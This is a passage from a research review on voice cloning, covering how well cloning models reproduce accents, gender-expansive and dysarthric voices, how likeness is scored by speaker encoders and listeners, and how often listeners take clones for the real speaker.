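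In October 2026, Zhong, Ross and colleagues tried a more detailed method in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*. They recorded four people, a man and a woman each from Scotland and Australia, reading two short passages. F5-TTS and another cloning model, MaskGCT, then generated sentences from one passage, using a clip from the other as the reference. A third system, SPARC, rebuilt real recordings from estimated movements of the speech organs. SPARC preserves pronunciation well but timbre less well, so the researchers used it to check whether listeners could distinguish pronunciation from timbre.

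The listeners came from the same region as the speaker they judged. They heard each copy next to the real recording of the same sentence, rated speaker and accent similarity separately, and marked the parts of the transcript where the accent differed. The team split the transcript into pieces of roughly a syllable and suggested marking three to seven of them. It recruited 60 people and kept 47, dropping those who marked far too little or too much, or who nearly always gave speaker and accent the same rating. The remaining 47 judged 200 pairs of recordings in total.

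Listeners agreed modestly on which pieces to mark, scoring between 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Zhong and colleagues say this is typical of similar tasks, such as marking which words a speaker stresses. The share of pieces marked had a correlation of 0.48 with accent ratings and 0.27 with speaker ratings, so the marks seem to concern accent more than voice. The accent and speaker ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with each other, even after the team removed the listeners who barely distinguished between them.

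SPARC's copies of the Australian woman show why it is useful to have listeners mark accent differences. Listeners gave the copies 1.14 out of 5 for speaker similarity and the lowest accent rating of the three systems, 2.77. Yet they marked fewer accent differences in them than in the clones from either of the other two systems, so the wrong voice had apparently lowered the accent rating.

The seven automatic measures tested did poorly. The best was an accent-recognition model called Voxlect, whose scores for whole sentences had a correlation of 0.46 with the marks. No measure got above 0.22 for individual pieces. One common speaker embedding tended to give higher scores to clips that listeners rated lower for accent, though noise reduction on the original recordings may have contributed.

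Both cloning models got lower accent ratings for the Scottish voices than for the Australian ones. F5-TTS scored about 2 out of 5 for the two Scots and about 3 for the two Australians. There were only two speakers per country, and different listeners rated each voice, so these results can't establish that the models handle Scottish accents worse in general.

### Accents that fade, and accents that won't go away

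Commercial services may weaken strong accents. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Sixty-seven listeners found that the accented speakers' clones sounded less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones did. This difference was clear for MiniMax and AnyVoice but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones got lower ratings overall. Listeners also found clones easier to understand than the real recordings, especially for the accented speakers.

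Yang and colleagues think the services shift accented speech towards the standard, making it clearer and less personal. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't ask listeners to rate accent directly. The two groups of speakers also came from different collections of recordings, so they may differ in more than accent.

*It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Gleason and Kaur, 2025) found that ElevenLabs and Speechify performed unequally across five regional accents of English. ElevenLabs has released new models since, so this finding may not describe its current service.

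When a model speaks a language the target speaker doesn't, the accent carries over instead. Li, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech*, studied models that learn by filling gaps in recordings. In training, the speech around each gap is in the same language as the missing part, but in cross-language use it is in a different language, and the model carries that language's pronunciation across. The team changed which parts of the training recordings they hid, which reduced the accent that native listeners heard from 4.3 to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 5. Whether an accent survives cloning therefore depends partly on how the developer trains the model.

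### Queer and transgender voices

In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (November 2026), Francis, Netzorg and colleagues compared clones of 14 speakers who identify as not cisgender, whom they call gender-expansive, with clones of 14 speakers they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Six TTS models each cloned every voice from about ten seconds of reference audio and read 15 sentences in it. Sixteen people rated clones of eight speakers, four from each group, from 0 to 100 for similarity to the original voice. Three embedding models (ECAPA-TDNN, TitaNet-L and ReDimNet-M) scored similarity for all 28 speakers.

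The last three columns of this table give each embedding model's result for the gender-expansive speakers relative to the others.

| TTS model | Listeners, gender-expansive | Listeners, others | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet-L | ReDimNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | better | no clear difference | better |
| E2 TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | better | better | better |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | better | no clear difference | better |
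| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | better | worse | no clear difference |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | no clear difference | no clear difference | better |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | worse | worse | worse |

Listeners rated the gender-expansive speakers' clones as closer to the originals than the other group's for three TTS models and less close for two, where the gaps were larger. For Zonos, they heard no clear difference, but the three embedding models each gave a different result. The XTTS result is more worrying because listeners rated its clones of gender-expansive speakers 12 points lower, yet none of the embedding models detected a deficit. A developer who relied on those models would have concluded that XTTS served both groups about equally well.

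The listening test had four speakers per group, so a couple of unusual voices could account for much of the difference. Francis and colleagues suggest that XTTS and LinaSpeech did worse because they were trained on people reading aloud, whereas F5-TTS and E2 TTS learned from more varied, spontaneous speech. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, developers could improve results by training on more varied speech, without labelling anyone's gender identity. That would avoid a risk the team raises, that a public dataset of queer and transgender voices could expose the speakers to abuse.

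Embedding models may also match listeners' judgements less closely for some groups of speakers than for others. *VIPBench* (2026) compared eleven models with human listeners across five groups of 20 speakers, and ten of the models did worst on the same group. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

### Dysarthric speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system, for example from cerebral palsy, that can make speech slow, slurred or hard to understand. Most cloning models have learned from the speech of people without it. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (June 2026), Singh, Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of eight dysarthric speakers with Higgs Audio V2, using one sentence of about seven seconds from each. They wanted to generate training data for speech recognition because recording sessions tire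 the speakers.

To check likeness, the researchers computed speaker embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. For several speakers, the clones formed a tight cluster around the real recording. The clones of one man, M05, were scattered and overlapped with other speakers' regions, and some clones of another, M02, were far from his real voice. The severity of the dysarthria doesn't explain this, since M05's is only moderate and a woman with moderate to severe dysarthria had a compact cluster. Such plots can distort distances, and no listeners judged the clones.

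Even imperfect clones were useful for training a speech recogniser. They reduced its errors on the speakers' real recordings from 31.6 to 26.0 percent of words, close to the 24.4 percent from training on real speech. M02's error rate fell despite the drift. M05's rose from 23.8 to 33.3 percent, but it also rose somewhat with real training data, so bad clones can't be the whole reason.

Earlier studies disagree about whether clones preserve the disorder. Anuprabha M, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, cloned speakers from the same collection with F5-TTS. For the more severely affected speakers, a speech recogniser recognised the clones more accurately than the originals, and the prosody matched less well, although the drop was small by the team's fairness measure. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*,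 reported that cloning preserved dysarthric characteristics well enough to sound real even to trained professionals. They also used speech-to-speech cloning, which may explain some of the difference because it can take its timing from a recording instead of generating it.

A clone that is clearer than the speaker may be what someone wants from a speaking aid, but the added clarity is a defect when the clone's speech is used to train a recogniser to understand that person's real speech.

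### What a poor copy means for the speaker

People who speak through a device become known to colleagues and strangers by its voice, as *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) points out, and the stock voices seldom reflect their culture or language. Cloning could help those who have recordings of themselves, but a clone without their accent would only partly solve the problem. They are also likely to notice that the accent is wrong. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which people told real recordings of themselves from clones 87 percent of the time, mainly by accent and prosody. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) objects that evaluations of synthetic voices for people who use these devices still rely on listeners who don't know the speaker.

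Listening tests have shown that some models copy some people's voices less faithfully than other people's. It is reasonable to infer that those people get a worse speaking aid, but none of these experiments followed anyone using a clone in daily life. The closest evidence comes from Michel and colleagues, who interviewed users of voice services and concluded that poor handling of accents could create new forms of exclusion.

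None of these studies tried to deceive anyone, so the idea that a poor copy also makes someone harder to impersonate is only an inference. A mother would probably notice if her son had lost his accent, but a bank employee who had never spoken to him would have nothing to compare the voice with. Speaker verification might not detect the change either. Yang and colleagues compared clones of accented and standard speakers using five embedding models, and found no difference after adjusting for how much each person's real recordings varied. Francis and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that the risk could even be higher for marginalised groups, because detectors of synthetic speech often fail on voices unlike those in their training data.

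## How is the likeness of a cloned voice measured?

Nearly all the likeness scores quoted so far came from software. In the usual test, a cloning model speaks a new sentence, imitating the voice in a reference recording. Three programs then assess the result. A speaker encoder, the network that computes speaker embeddings, compares the generated voice with the reference. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and the mistakes in its transcript give the word error rate. A third program predicts how people would rate the sound quality. Developers repeat this for a thousand or more sentences and publish the averages.

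### What the software calculates

Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine of the angle between two speaker embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have many more numbers than the three in this example. If the reference gives (2, 1, 2) and the clone gives (1, 2, 2), the top is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. Each list has a length of √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A stranger whose recording gives (2, −2, 1) would score 4/9, or about 0.44, against the same reference.

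The score depends only on the direction of each list, so (4, 2, 4) gets the same scores as (2, 1, 2). A score is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same encoder, so 0.7 doesn't mean that two voices are 70 percent alike.

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript, divided by the number of words in the script. Suppose the script is "Please don't call me after six" and the recogniser's transcript is "Please call me after sick". One word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. Losing "don't" reverses the message, but it counts the same as the error in "six". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Position*, a critique of how developers evaluate TTS, that the measure ignores whether the key information gets through.

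The recogniser also makes its own mistakes. On the most common English test, it gets 2.14 percent of words wrong in real recordings but only 1.50 percent in PilotTTS's clones. *Seed-TTS* (2024), a report from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, offers the explanation that a low rate typically means "standardized" speech, which is easier to recognise but has less accent and expression. A very low error rate can therefore be a sign that a clone sounds less like the original speaker.

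Quality predictors such as UTMOS and DNSMOS are trained on clips that people have rated, usually from 1 to 5. They too can score clones higher than real speech. Zadorozhnyy and colleagues report a UTMOS score of 3.52 for real English recordings and 3.67 for F5-TTS's clones of the same speakers. Yang, Wang and colleagues note that DNSMOS's scores for synthetic speech are doubtful because it was trained on the output of noise-reduction software. Neither predictor measures how much a clone sounds like the speaker.

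### How an encoder learns to tell people apart

Speaker encoders learn from recordings labelled only with the speaker's identity. One common training set, VoxCeleb2, has about 6,000 speakers, mostly celebrities in online interviews. In classification training, the network learns a point for each training speaker and is trained to place every clip closer to its own speaker's point than to any other, often by a fixed margin. In prototypical training, it is trained to place each clip closer to the average of the same speaker's other clips than to any other speaker's average. Developers can then use the network on people who weren't in the training data.

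Tests of cloning often use ECAPA-TDNN, WavLM or both. ECAPA-TDNN is a network that condenses a recording of any length into one embedding, giving some moments more weight than others. WavLM is a general speech model that Microsoft trained on unlabelled audio. Developers often combine them, using WavLM to turn the sound into detailed features and ECAPA-TDNN to condense these into an embedding.

Encoders were built for speaker verification, in which software decides whether a recording comes from a claimed person. The software accepts a pair of recordings if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of impostors accepted but increases the number of genuine speakers rejected. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent. An encoder that wrongly rejects 15 of 1,000 matching pairs and wrongly accepts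 15 of 1,000 mismatched pairs has an EER of 1.5 percent, which is typical of a good encoder on celebrity interviews.

Developers want a low EER for the encoder but a high one for the clones. To test clones, researchers look for a threshold that separates clone-to-real similarities from real-to-real ones. An EER of 0 percent means that the encoder can always distinguish the clones from real speech, and 50 percent means that it does no better than chance.

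Carbonneau and colleagues showed that irrelevant differences between recordings easily affect this test. They divided each person's real recordings into two groups and tested whether seven encoders could tell the groups apart. Both groups had the same speaker, so the error rate should have been 50 percent, and it was when the recordings were divided at random. It fell to between 30 and 39 percent when one group had the shorter clips and the other the longer ones. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered it to between 15 and 38 percent, and adding noise as strong as the speech lowered it to 10 percent or less. One popular encoder, GE2E, almost always separated the groups after a simple change to the balance of treble and bass, which listeners would not mistake for a change of speaker.

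Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the model speak the same sentences as in the real recordings, so that the lengths are similar, and matching the tonal balance before scoring. Matching the balance brought the rates back to between 44 and 50 percent. They also advise measuring the noise level in both sets of recordings.

### Seed-TTS-Eval and CV3-Eval

Most developers report results on Seed-TTS-Eval, which ByteDance published with its Seed-TTS model. It has 1,000 English items from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and 2,000 Mandarin items from another public collection. Each item contains two real recordings of one person. The first, 3 to 20 seconds long, is the reference. The model has to speak the words of the second recording, which developers can also score as a human baseline. The official encoder is the large version of WavLM, fine-tuned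 for speaker verification. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) describes a further set of about 400 difficult Chinese sentences, including tongue twisters and repeated phrases.

Common Voice is public, so a cloning model may have trained on recordings of the people in the test. Kim and colleagues therefore removed all Common Voice recordings from their training data. Some people who run the test don't measure likeness. The tool documented in EvalScope's *seed tts eval* calculates only word errors by default, because measuring speaker similarity requires separate software.

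Alibaba's CosyVoice team introduced CV3-Eval in *CosyVoice 3* (2025) because scores on the older test had become too similar. Its main part has 500 items in each of nine languages, and the team deliberately kept reference recordings with background noise or long silences. F5-TTS got 8.90 percent of English words wrong on CV3-Eval, compared with 1.83 percent on Seed-TTS-Eval. Other parts test cloning from one language to another, rare words and emotion. CV3-Eval measures likeness with a different encoder, ERes2Net, and audio quality with DNSMOS.

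The emotion test includes sentences whose meaning doesn't match the mood of the reference clip, such as a neutral sentence paired with an angry clip. Accuracy dropped sharply on these, especially for sadness and anger. The team concluded that models take most of the emotion from the text, which they could not have learned from a single similarity score.

### The scores of 2026

The table shows speaker similarity on Seed-TTS-Eval from three 2026 reports. Prompt-consistency inference is the correction described earlier, which repeatedly resets F5-TTS's noisy copy of the reference clip to its correct value.

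| System | English | Chinese | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCPM2 | 0.753 | 0.795 | an unnamed speaker verification model |
| PilotTTS | 0.815 | 0.862 | not stated |
| F5-TTS | 0.664 | 0.750 | ECAPA-TDNN on WavLM features |
| F5-TTS with prompt-consistency inference | 0.685 | 0.765 | ECAPA-TDNN on WavLM features |
| Real recordings | 0.734 | 0.755 | ECAPA-TDNN on WavLM features |

Li, Guo and colleagues claim that PilotTTS has the highest similarity on both sets. They give its English score as 0.815, which is 0.053 higher than that of Seed-TTS. But they do not say which encoder produced the 0.815, and the choice of encoder can change a score by more than 0.053.

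*CosyVoice 3* scored several systems with both WavLM and ERes2Net. On English, MaskGCT scored higher than F5-TTS with WavLM (0.714 against 0.647) but lower with ERes2Net (0.730 against 0.742), so which system appears to make the closer copies depends on the encoder. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't convert one encoder's scores into the other's. The comparison with real recordings also depends on the encoder. F5-TTS scored well below the recordings' 0.734 with WavLM, but matched their 0.742 with ERes2Net.

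Li, Guo and colleagues seem to have copied their figures for rival systems from *CosyVoice 3*, since the figures match its WavLM column, but they don't name the encoder they used to score PilotTTS. If it was WavLM, PilotTTS beats the smaller CosyVoice 3 model by 0.097 on English. If it was ERes2Net, PilotTTS should be compared with that model's ERes2Net score of 0.790, which reduces its lead to 0.025. Without knowing the encoder, readers also can't tell how much closer PilotTTS's copies are to the original voices than F5-TTS's.

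Scores may not be comparable even when the encoders have the same name. Mikheev and colleagues scored one set of clones with three encoders and got 0.766 from ECAPA-TDNN, 0.866 from Resemblyzer and 0.944 from a smaller version of WavLM. That version of WavLM gave every system in the test at least 0.847, which is higher than any system in the table above scores on English. Readers therefore need to know which version of WavLM a report used.

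PilotTTS receives an embedding from an encoder called CAM++ as part of its input. If the scoring encoder were CAM++ or a closely related encoder, a high score would partly show that the model had reproduced its own input. Yang, Wang and colleagues warn that the same circularity with WavLM can push scores above 0.8 without making the copies any better. They also found that teams differ in which audio they score. Real recordings in one test got 0.754 when only the new speech was scored, but 0.905 when the scored audio included the reference clip.

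Similarity scores are safer to compare within one experiment than across reports. F5-TTS's English score is 0.647, 0.664, 0.670 or 0.671 depending on the report, a spread of 0.024 for what is nominally the same model. That is more than the 0.021 it gained from prompt-consistency inference. The gain is still believable because Zadorozhnyy and colleagues ran the model with and without the correction on the same sentences, with the same starting noise and settings. Similarity fell in only one case, from 0.696 to 0.694 for ZipVoice on the English set. They reported no listening test, so it is unknown whether a person would notice the improvement.

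### How a clone can beat a real recording

VoxCPM2's clones score 0.753 for likeness in English, and second recordings of the real speakers score 0.734. *Seed-TTS* reported a similar result in 2024, with 0.762 for clones and 0.730 for real recordings. Taken literally, these scores mean that a clone resembles the speaker's first recording more closely than the speaker's own second recording does.

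A clone can score higher for likeness to the reference recording than a second real recording of the same person, because encoders respond to noise and tonal balance as well as to the voice. Suppose a woman records the reference in her kitchen, sounding tired, and a second sentence in her car the next morning. A clone made from the kitchen recording keeps the echo and the tiredness, which her car recording lacks. ByteDance's team similarly explains that two real recordings of one person can differ in style and background, while the clone stays close to its reference.

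The human score thus estimates how much two recordings of the same person usually resemble each other, so a clone can exceed it without being a perfect copy. A model that reproduces one short recording very closely may be worse at sounding like that person on another day. Comparing each clone with several real recordings from different occasions would help, and the four-clip average that Mikheev and colleagues used was a step in this direction.

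Processing alone can lower the similarity score of a real voice. When ByteDance's team converted the real English recordings into the features its model uses and back into sound, their similarity to the reference fell from 0.730 to 0.702, even though the speakers and words were the same.

Developers also use speaker embeddings while building their models. For VoxCPM2, the VoxCPM team selected training references whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.7 to that of the target clip. MimicLM was trained to favour those of its own outputs that software scored as closer to the target. A team that compares several versions of a model will also tend to release one that scores well. These practices favour clones that score well with the encoder, including for reasons listeners can't hear, while the real recordings in the test haven't been selected in this way. Testing with an encoder that wasn't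 used in development would reduce the problem, although encoders trained on similar data may share the same weaknesses.

### Should geometry replace the equal error rate?

Researchers usually choose an encoder with a low EER, assuming that an encoder that is good at telling people apart is also good at judging how alike they sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (September 2026) and proposed a replacement for EER.

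The researchers trained encoders in 35 ways, combining seven training methods with five network set-ups, and ran each combination three times. They then compared the encoders' similarity scores with ratings from 13 listeners, who had judged how alike pairs of speakers sounded on a scale from 1 to 6. They used only the 16,905 pairs of different people, because including same-person pairs would have made the task too easy. A program that gave every same-person pair a 1 and every other pair a 0 would already have agreed well with the listeners.

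Agreement between an encoder and listeners was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across the 35 combinations, an encoder's EER was almost unrelated to its agreement with listeners (correlation 0.07). Agreement depended heavily on the training method. Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN both had an EER of 1.47 percent, but the one trained by classification had an agreement of 0.11 and the one trained by the prototypical method had 0.41.

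Chen, Dong and colleagues explain the difference by how widely an encoder spreads speakers out. They averaged each speaker's embeddings and calculated how much these averages vary in each independent direction. If those variances are λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, the effective dimensionality is:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

With three equal variances of 1, d = 3²/3 = 3. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, d = 10²/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction. Encoders with a lower d agreed better with listeners (the correlation between d and agreement was −0.95). The team attributes this to human hearing, citing earlier work in which a few dimensions were enough to describe how people judge voices.

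Some other feature of the training methods could produce a correlation like this by affecting both quantities. The 35 results also came from only seven methods, so they are not fully independent. The team therefore retrained ECAPA-TDNN with shorter embeddings. For the classification method with the poorest agreement, cutting the embedding from 192 numbers to three raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.74. This is good evidence that shortening the embedding brings the ranking closer to human judgement.

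It does not show that a low d makes a good measure of cloning. The encoder that agreed best with listeners had an EER of 20.5 percent, so it mistook one person for another about a fifth of the time. Chen, Dong and colleagues reply that people do about as badly with unfamiliar voices. That is a fair defence if the aim is to predict what a stranger will say, but a poor one if the clone is for the speaker's family, who notice much more, or if the question is whether a clone would get past speaker verification.

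A low d can also mean that an encoder has stopped working. In two of three runs, a different classification method with three-number embeddings produced encoders with a d of about 1.1 and an EER above 40 percent, which is close to guessing. Average agreement for that method fell to 0.29. Choosing encoders by geometry alone could mean picking one of these, so the EER remains useful for ruling out failed encoders.

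The experiment also contained no clones. It tested which of two strangers sounds more like a third person, whereas a test of cloning has to detect slight differences between a good copy and its target. A good copy and its target would fall near the top of the scale, a region the experiment left out by excluding recordings of the same person. Clones also have artefacts that real voices don't. Each pair received only about two ratings, so the ratings are noisy, though the noise affects every encoder.

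The most useful finding may be that switching ECAPA-TDNN from classification to prototypical training nearly quadrupled its agreement with listeners without raising its EER. Developers of cloning tests could adopt encoders trained this way now and check them on clones, even if they don't accept the theory about dimensions.

### What listeners rate

Developers often use a listening test alongside the software. For a similarity mean opinion score (SMOS), people hear a clone and a reference and rate how alike the voices are, usually from 1 to 5. For a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), they hear two versions of a sentence and say which is better and by how much. CMOS originally measured naturalness, but some teams use it for likeness.

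In a ByteDance test, listeners heard a reference clip, then a clone and a real recording of the same sentence in random order. They rated their preference on a scale from −2 to +2, judging speaker similarity and expressiveness together. The clones averaged −0.07 in English and −0.08 in Mandarin, where 0 means no overall preference. The team treats differences smaller than 0.1 as insignificant and says earlier models it tested scored below −1.

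An average near zero can result from strong opinions that cancel out. If five listeners give a clone +2 and five give it −2, the average is 0, the same as if all ten had heard no difference. The question also combined two qualities, so a clone's liveliness could make up for a less accurate voice. Some listeners did notice a difference over several sentences, because the real people varied their delivery more than the clones did.

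Listeners can hear differences that encoders do not detect. When ByteDance's team fine-tuned Seed-TTS on between one and ten hours of speech from each of five people, similarity rose only from 0.779 to 0.789, but listeners preferred the fine-tuned version by 0.37, a clear margin by the team's standard. The team heard subtler prosody and more of each person's way of pronouncing the ends of sentences. Kim and colleagues found a milder mismatch: their larger model had the highest average similarity but came second in listeners' preferences.

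The instructions to listeners define what likeness means in a test. *VoiceStar* (2025), which describes a TTS model, reproduces a form on which listeners choose from seven answers to judge which of two clips is closer to a reference. They are asked to consider "voice timbre, accent, speaking style, and recording condition" and to allow for natural variation. A clone can therefore score better by reproducing the sound of the room, as it can when an encoder measures likeness. Because one answer covers all four qualities, readers also can't tell from the result whether a clone lost because of its accent or its timbre.

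Ratings from different studies are hard to compare. They vary with the equipment, the listener's mood and the other clips in the test, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues. The best systems now also score close together near the top of the five-point scale. Listeners are usually strangers to the speaker, and Carbonneau and colleagues point out that strangers struggle to judge habits such as rhythm and pronunciation.

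Neither scale measures how many people would mistake the clone for the real speaker. CMOS scores are relative, so a clone can score higher than another clone on every sentence without convincing any listener that it is the real speaker.

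## Do listeners take a clone for the real person?

In tests of cloned voices, listeners judge either whether a voice is real or generated, or whether two recordings come from the same person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which argues that voices are not unique in the way fingerprints are, treats these as separate tasks. A phone caller impersonating someone mainly needs the voice to pass as that person's, although an obviously synthetic voice could also give the caller away.

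### The 2024 study

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) put the two questions to separate groups. They used recordings of 220 people in the United States who had answered prompts through a web page. ElevenLabs' instant cloning service copied each voice from the answers to the first two prompts. The clips averaged 5.4 seconds, and three quarters of the trials used single sentences read aloud.

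In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be generated. The median rate of "same" answers was 100 percent for two real clips of one person, 83.3 percent for a real clip and a clone of the same person, and 11.1 percent for two different people. The last figure was low even though the team had deliberately paired people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything. Across all the pairs they heard, 59 percent of listeners answered "same" for every genuine pair, and 27 percent did so for every pair with a clone.

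In the naturalness experiment, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or generated. Half the clips were clones, and listeners first heard two labelled examples of each kind. They correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real clips and 60.8 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

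The two rates add up to well over 100 percent, so some of the clones that one group labelled as generated must have sounded like the right person to the other group. A cloned voice can therefore have audible flaws and still be mistaken for a particular person's, at least when the listener has no reason to suspect a machine.

### VIPBench

*VIPBench*, which Xudong Tang and Matthew Groh of Northwestern University released in November 2026, covers the identity question on a much larger scale. It contains 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. In each trial the listener heard a real recording, a beep and a second recording, then answered "Are these two clips from the same speaker?" The real recordings were conversational speech from interviews and podcasts. Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial TTS system, generated the clones, which spoke sentences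 from podcast transcripts.

The table shows how often listeners answered "same" in the two studies. The VIPBench figures are averages over pairs, and those for Barrington and colleagues are medians over listeners.

| Second recording | VIPBench | Barrington and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% | no separate figure |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% | 100% |
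| A clone of the same person | 59% | 83.3% |
| A different person | 26% | 11.1% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% | 3.6% |

The 59 percent for clones means little without the figures on either side of it. Listeners accepted only 69 percent of genuine pairs, and they accepted 26 percent of pairs of different people. The clone's position between these two is:

(0.59 − 0.26) / (0.69 − 0.26) = 0.33 / 0.43 ≈ 0.77

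By this measure, a clone gets about 77 percent of the way from a stranger to the speaker, which doesn't mean that the clones fooled 77 percent of people. The same calculation for Barrington and colleagues gives (83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1), or about 81 percent. The two results are much closer than the studies' raw rates, though medians and averages aren't strictly comparable.

Tang and Groh emphasise that listeners judged a clone and its source speaker to be different people in 41 percent of responses. Cloning accounts for only part of that, because listeners made the same judgement about two genuine recordings of one person 31 percent of the time. They answered "same person" 22 points less often when two genuine clips came from different occasions than when both came from one recording, and another 10 points less often when a clone replaced the second clip. The clone comparison is fairly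 well controlled, because the software made each clone from the recording it replaced, although the clone spoke different words.

The number of listeners overstates how widely the answers were spread, since ten people gave 30 percent of them and a hundred gave 77 percent. Each clone pair received only about ten judgements, compared with about forty for a pair of different real recordings. Ten judgements per pair are enough for a good average over 400 clone pairs, but not for a reliable conclusion about any one clone.

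### Why encoders predict listeners only partly

Tang and Groh also tested how well eleven speech models predict these answers. For each pair, they compared the models' similarity scores, computed from embeddings, with the share of listeners who answered "same". No model could predict those shares perfectly, because some of the variation is chance. If 60 percent of all possible listeners would hear a pair as one person, between four and eight out of ten listeners will usually say "same". A model that predicted exactly 60 percent would therefore still often miss the recorded result.

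The noise ceiling is an estimate of how much a perfect model could explain. Tang and Groh split the listeners at random into two halves and calculated the share of "same" answers for every pair in each half. The correlation r between the halves was about 0.544. Half the listeners give noisier shares than all of them, so the researchers applied a standard correction, the Spearman-Brown formula:

ceiling = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.088 / 1.544 ≈ 0.705

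About 70.5 percent of the variation between pairs is therefore consistent across listeners, and the rest is chance. The scores of the best model, a speaker encoder called Resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656 with the listeners' answers. The model thus explains 43 percent of the total variation (0.656 squared), which is 61 percent of the consistent variation.

Part of the shortfall comes from training encoders on speaker labels. The four best encoders matched clones to the people they copy with equal error rates of only 3.0 to 4.6 percent, yet listeners often thought the clones were someone else. With all eleven models, listeners accepted generated voices with high similarity scores less often than the results for real recordings predicted. Listeners seem to notice something in the clones that the encoders largely ignore. It could be prosody, since encoders represent rhythm poorly, or small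 synthesis artefacts.

Tang and Groh fitted regressions to predict the listeners' answers from the encoders' existing embeddings, but this didn't help much, and the best correlation was still only about 0.68. They suggest training new encoders directly on human judgements, since none of the models they tested had been trained that way.

The 61 percent also depends heavily on the choice of recordings. Of the 9,800 pairs, 8,100 contain a morph, a blend of two people's cloned voices. Many of these are deliberately borderline, and listeners accepted roughly half-and-half blends as the reference speaker 37 percent of the time. On the 900 pairs of real recordings alone, Resemblyzer's correlation with listeners was 0.859. An encoder therefore predicts how people hear ordinary recordings better than the overall figure implies, and predicts how they hear clones and blends less well.

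An individual listener's answers don't predict other people's answers very well either. On average, a listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73 percent of pairs. Resemblyzer matched the majority on 79 percent, even though its equal error rate on real recordings was 12 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for four of the other models. This supports the finding by Chen, Dong and colleagues that a low error rate is a poor predictor of agreement with listeners.

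### Why the two studies' rates differ

The studies differ most on the genuine pairs, 100 percent against 69, so the quality of the clones can't be the main explanation. The recording conditions differ more. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their answers through the same web page, probably in one sitting with one microphone. The public figures in VIPBench spoke on different occasions, in different rooms and moods. When both clips came from a single VIPBench recording, listeners accepted 91 percent of pairs, much closer to the 2024 result. Barrington and colleagues' clones had a similar advantage, since the service made them from the same set of recordings as the real clips.

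Read speech probably helped too. People vary their delivery less when they read single sentences than when they talk in an interview, and Barrington and colleagues report more "same" answers for scripted clips. They also report more "same" answers for longer clips, but that would have the opposite effect, because VIPBench's clips were about twice as long.

The instructions also differed. Barrington and colleagues told listeners to focus only on the speaker's identity and to ignore how they talked and what they said. VIPBench's question was whether both clips are "from" the same speaker, and strictly speaking, a clone isn't. A listener who suspected a clone could therefore answer "different" even if the voice sounded right. Whether many did so depends on what they knew. The consent page for a similar listening study, *Mapping Computational Personality Rights via Audio Embeddings and Human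 Perception* from Northwestern University's Human-AI Collaboration Lab, says that some voices may be generated, but it doesn't name VIPBench.

Familiarity with the speakers explains less than VIPBench's use of public figures might suggest. After each pair, listeners picked the first speaker's name from four options or said they didn't know. They failed to name the speaker in 78 percent of trials, and some correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so most of the judgements were about strangers' voices, as in the 2024 study. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) note in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that familiarity greatly helps people hear past the variation in one person's voice, so it should also have raised VIPBench's rate for genuine pairs.

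The studies cannot show how much the choice of cloning system matters, because each used a different system and different speakers. Tang and Groh also tested clones from CosyVoice 2, but with 60 pairs from ten speakers, the test could detect only large differences.

### Real or generated, since 2024

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) also tested naturalness, using 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online guessing game. The players recognised 61.3 percent of the clips from commercial systems as generated, almost exactly the rate Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs. They did better on older kinds of system, and recognised 71.2 percent of all generated clips.

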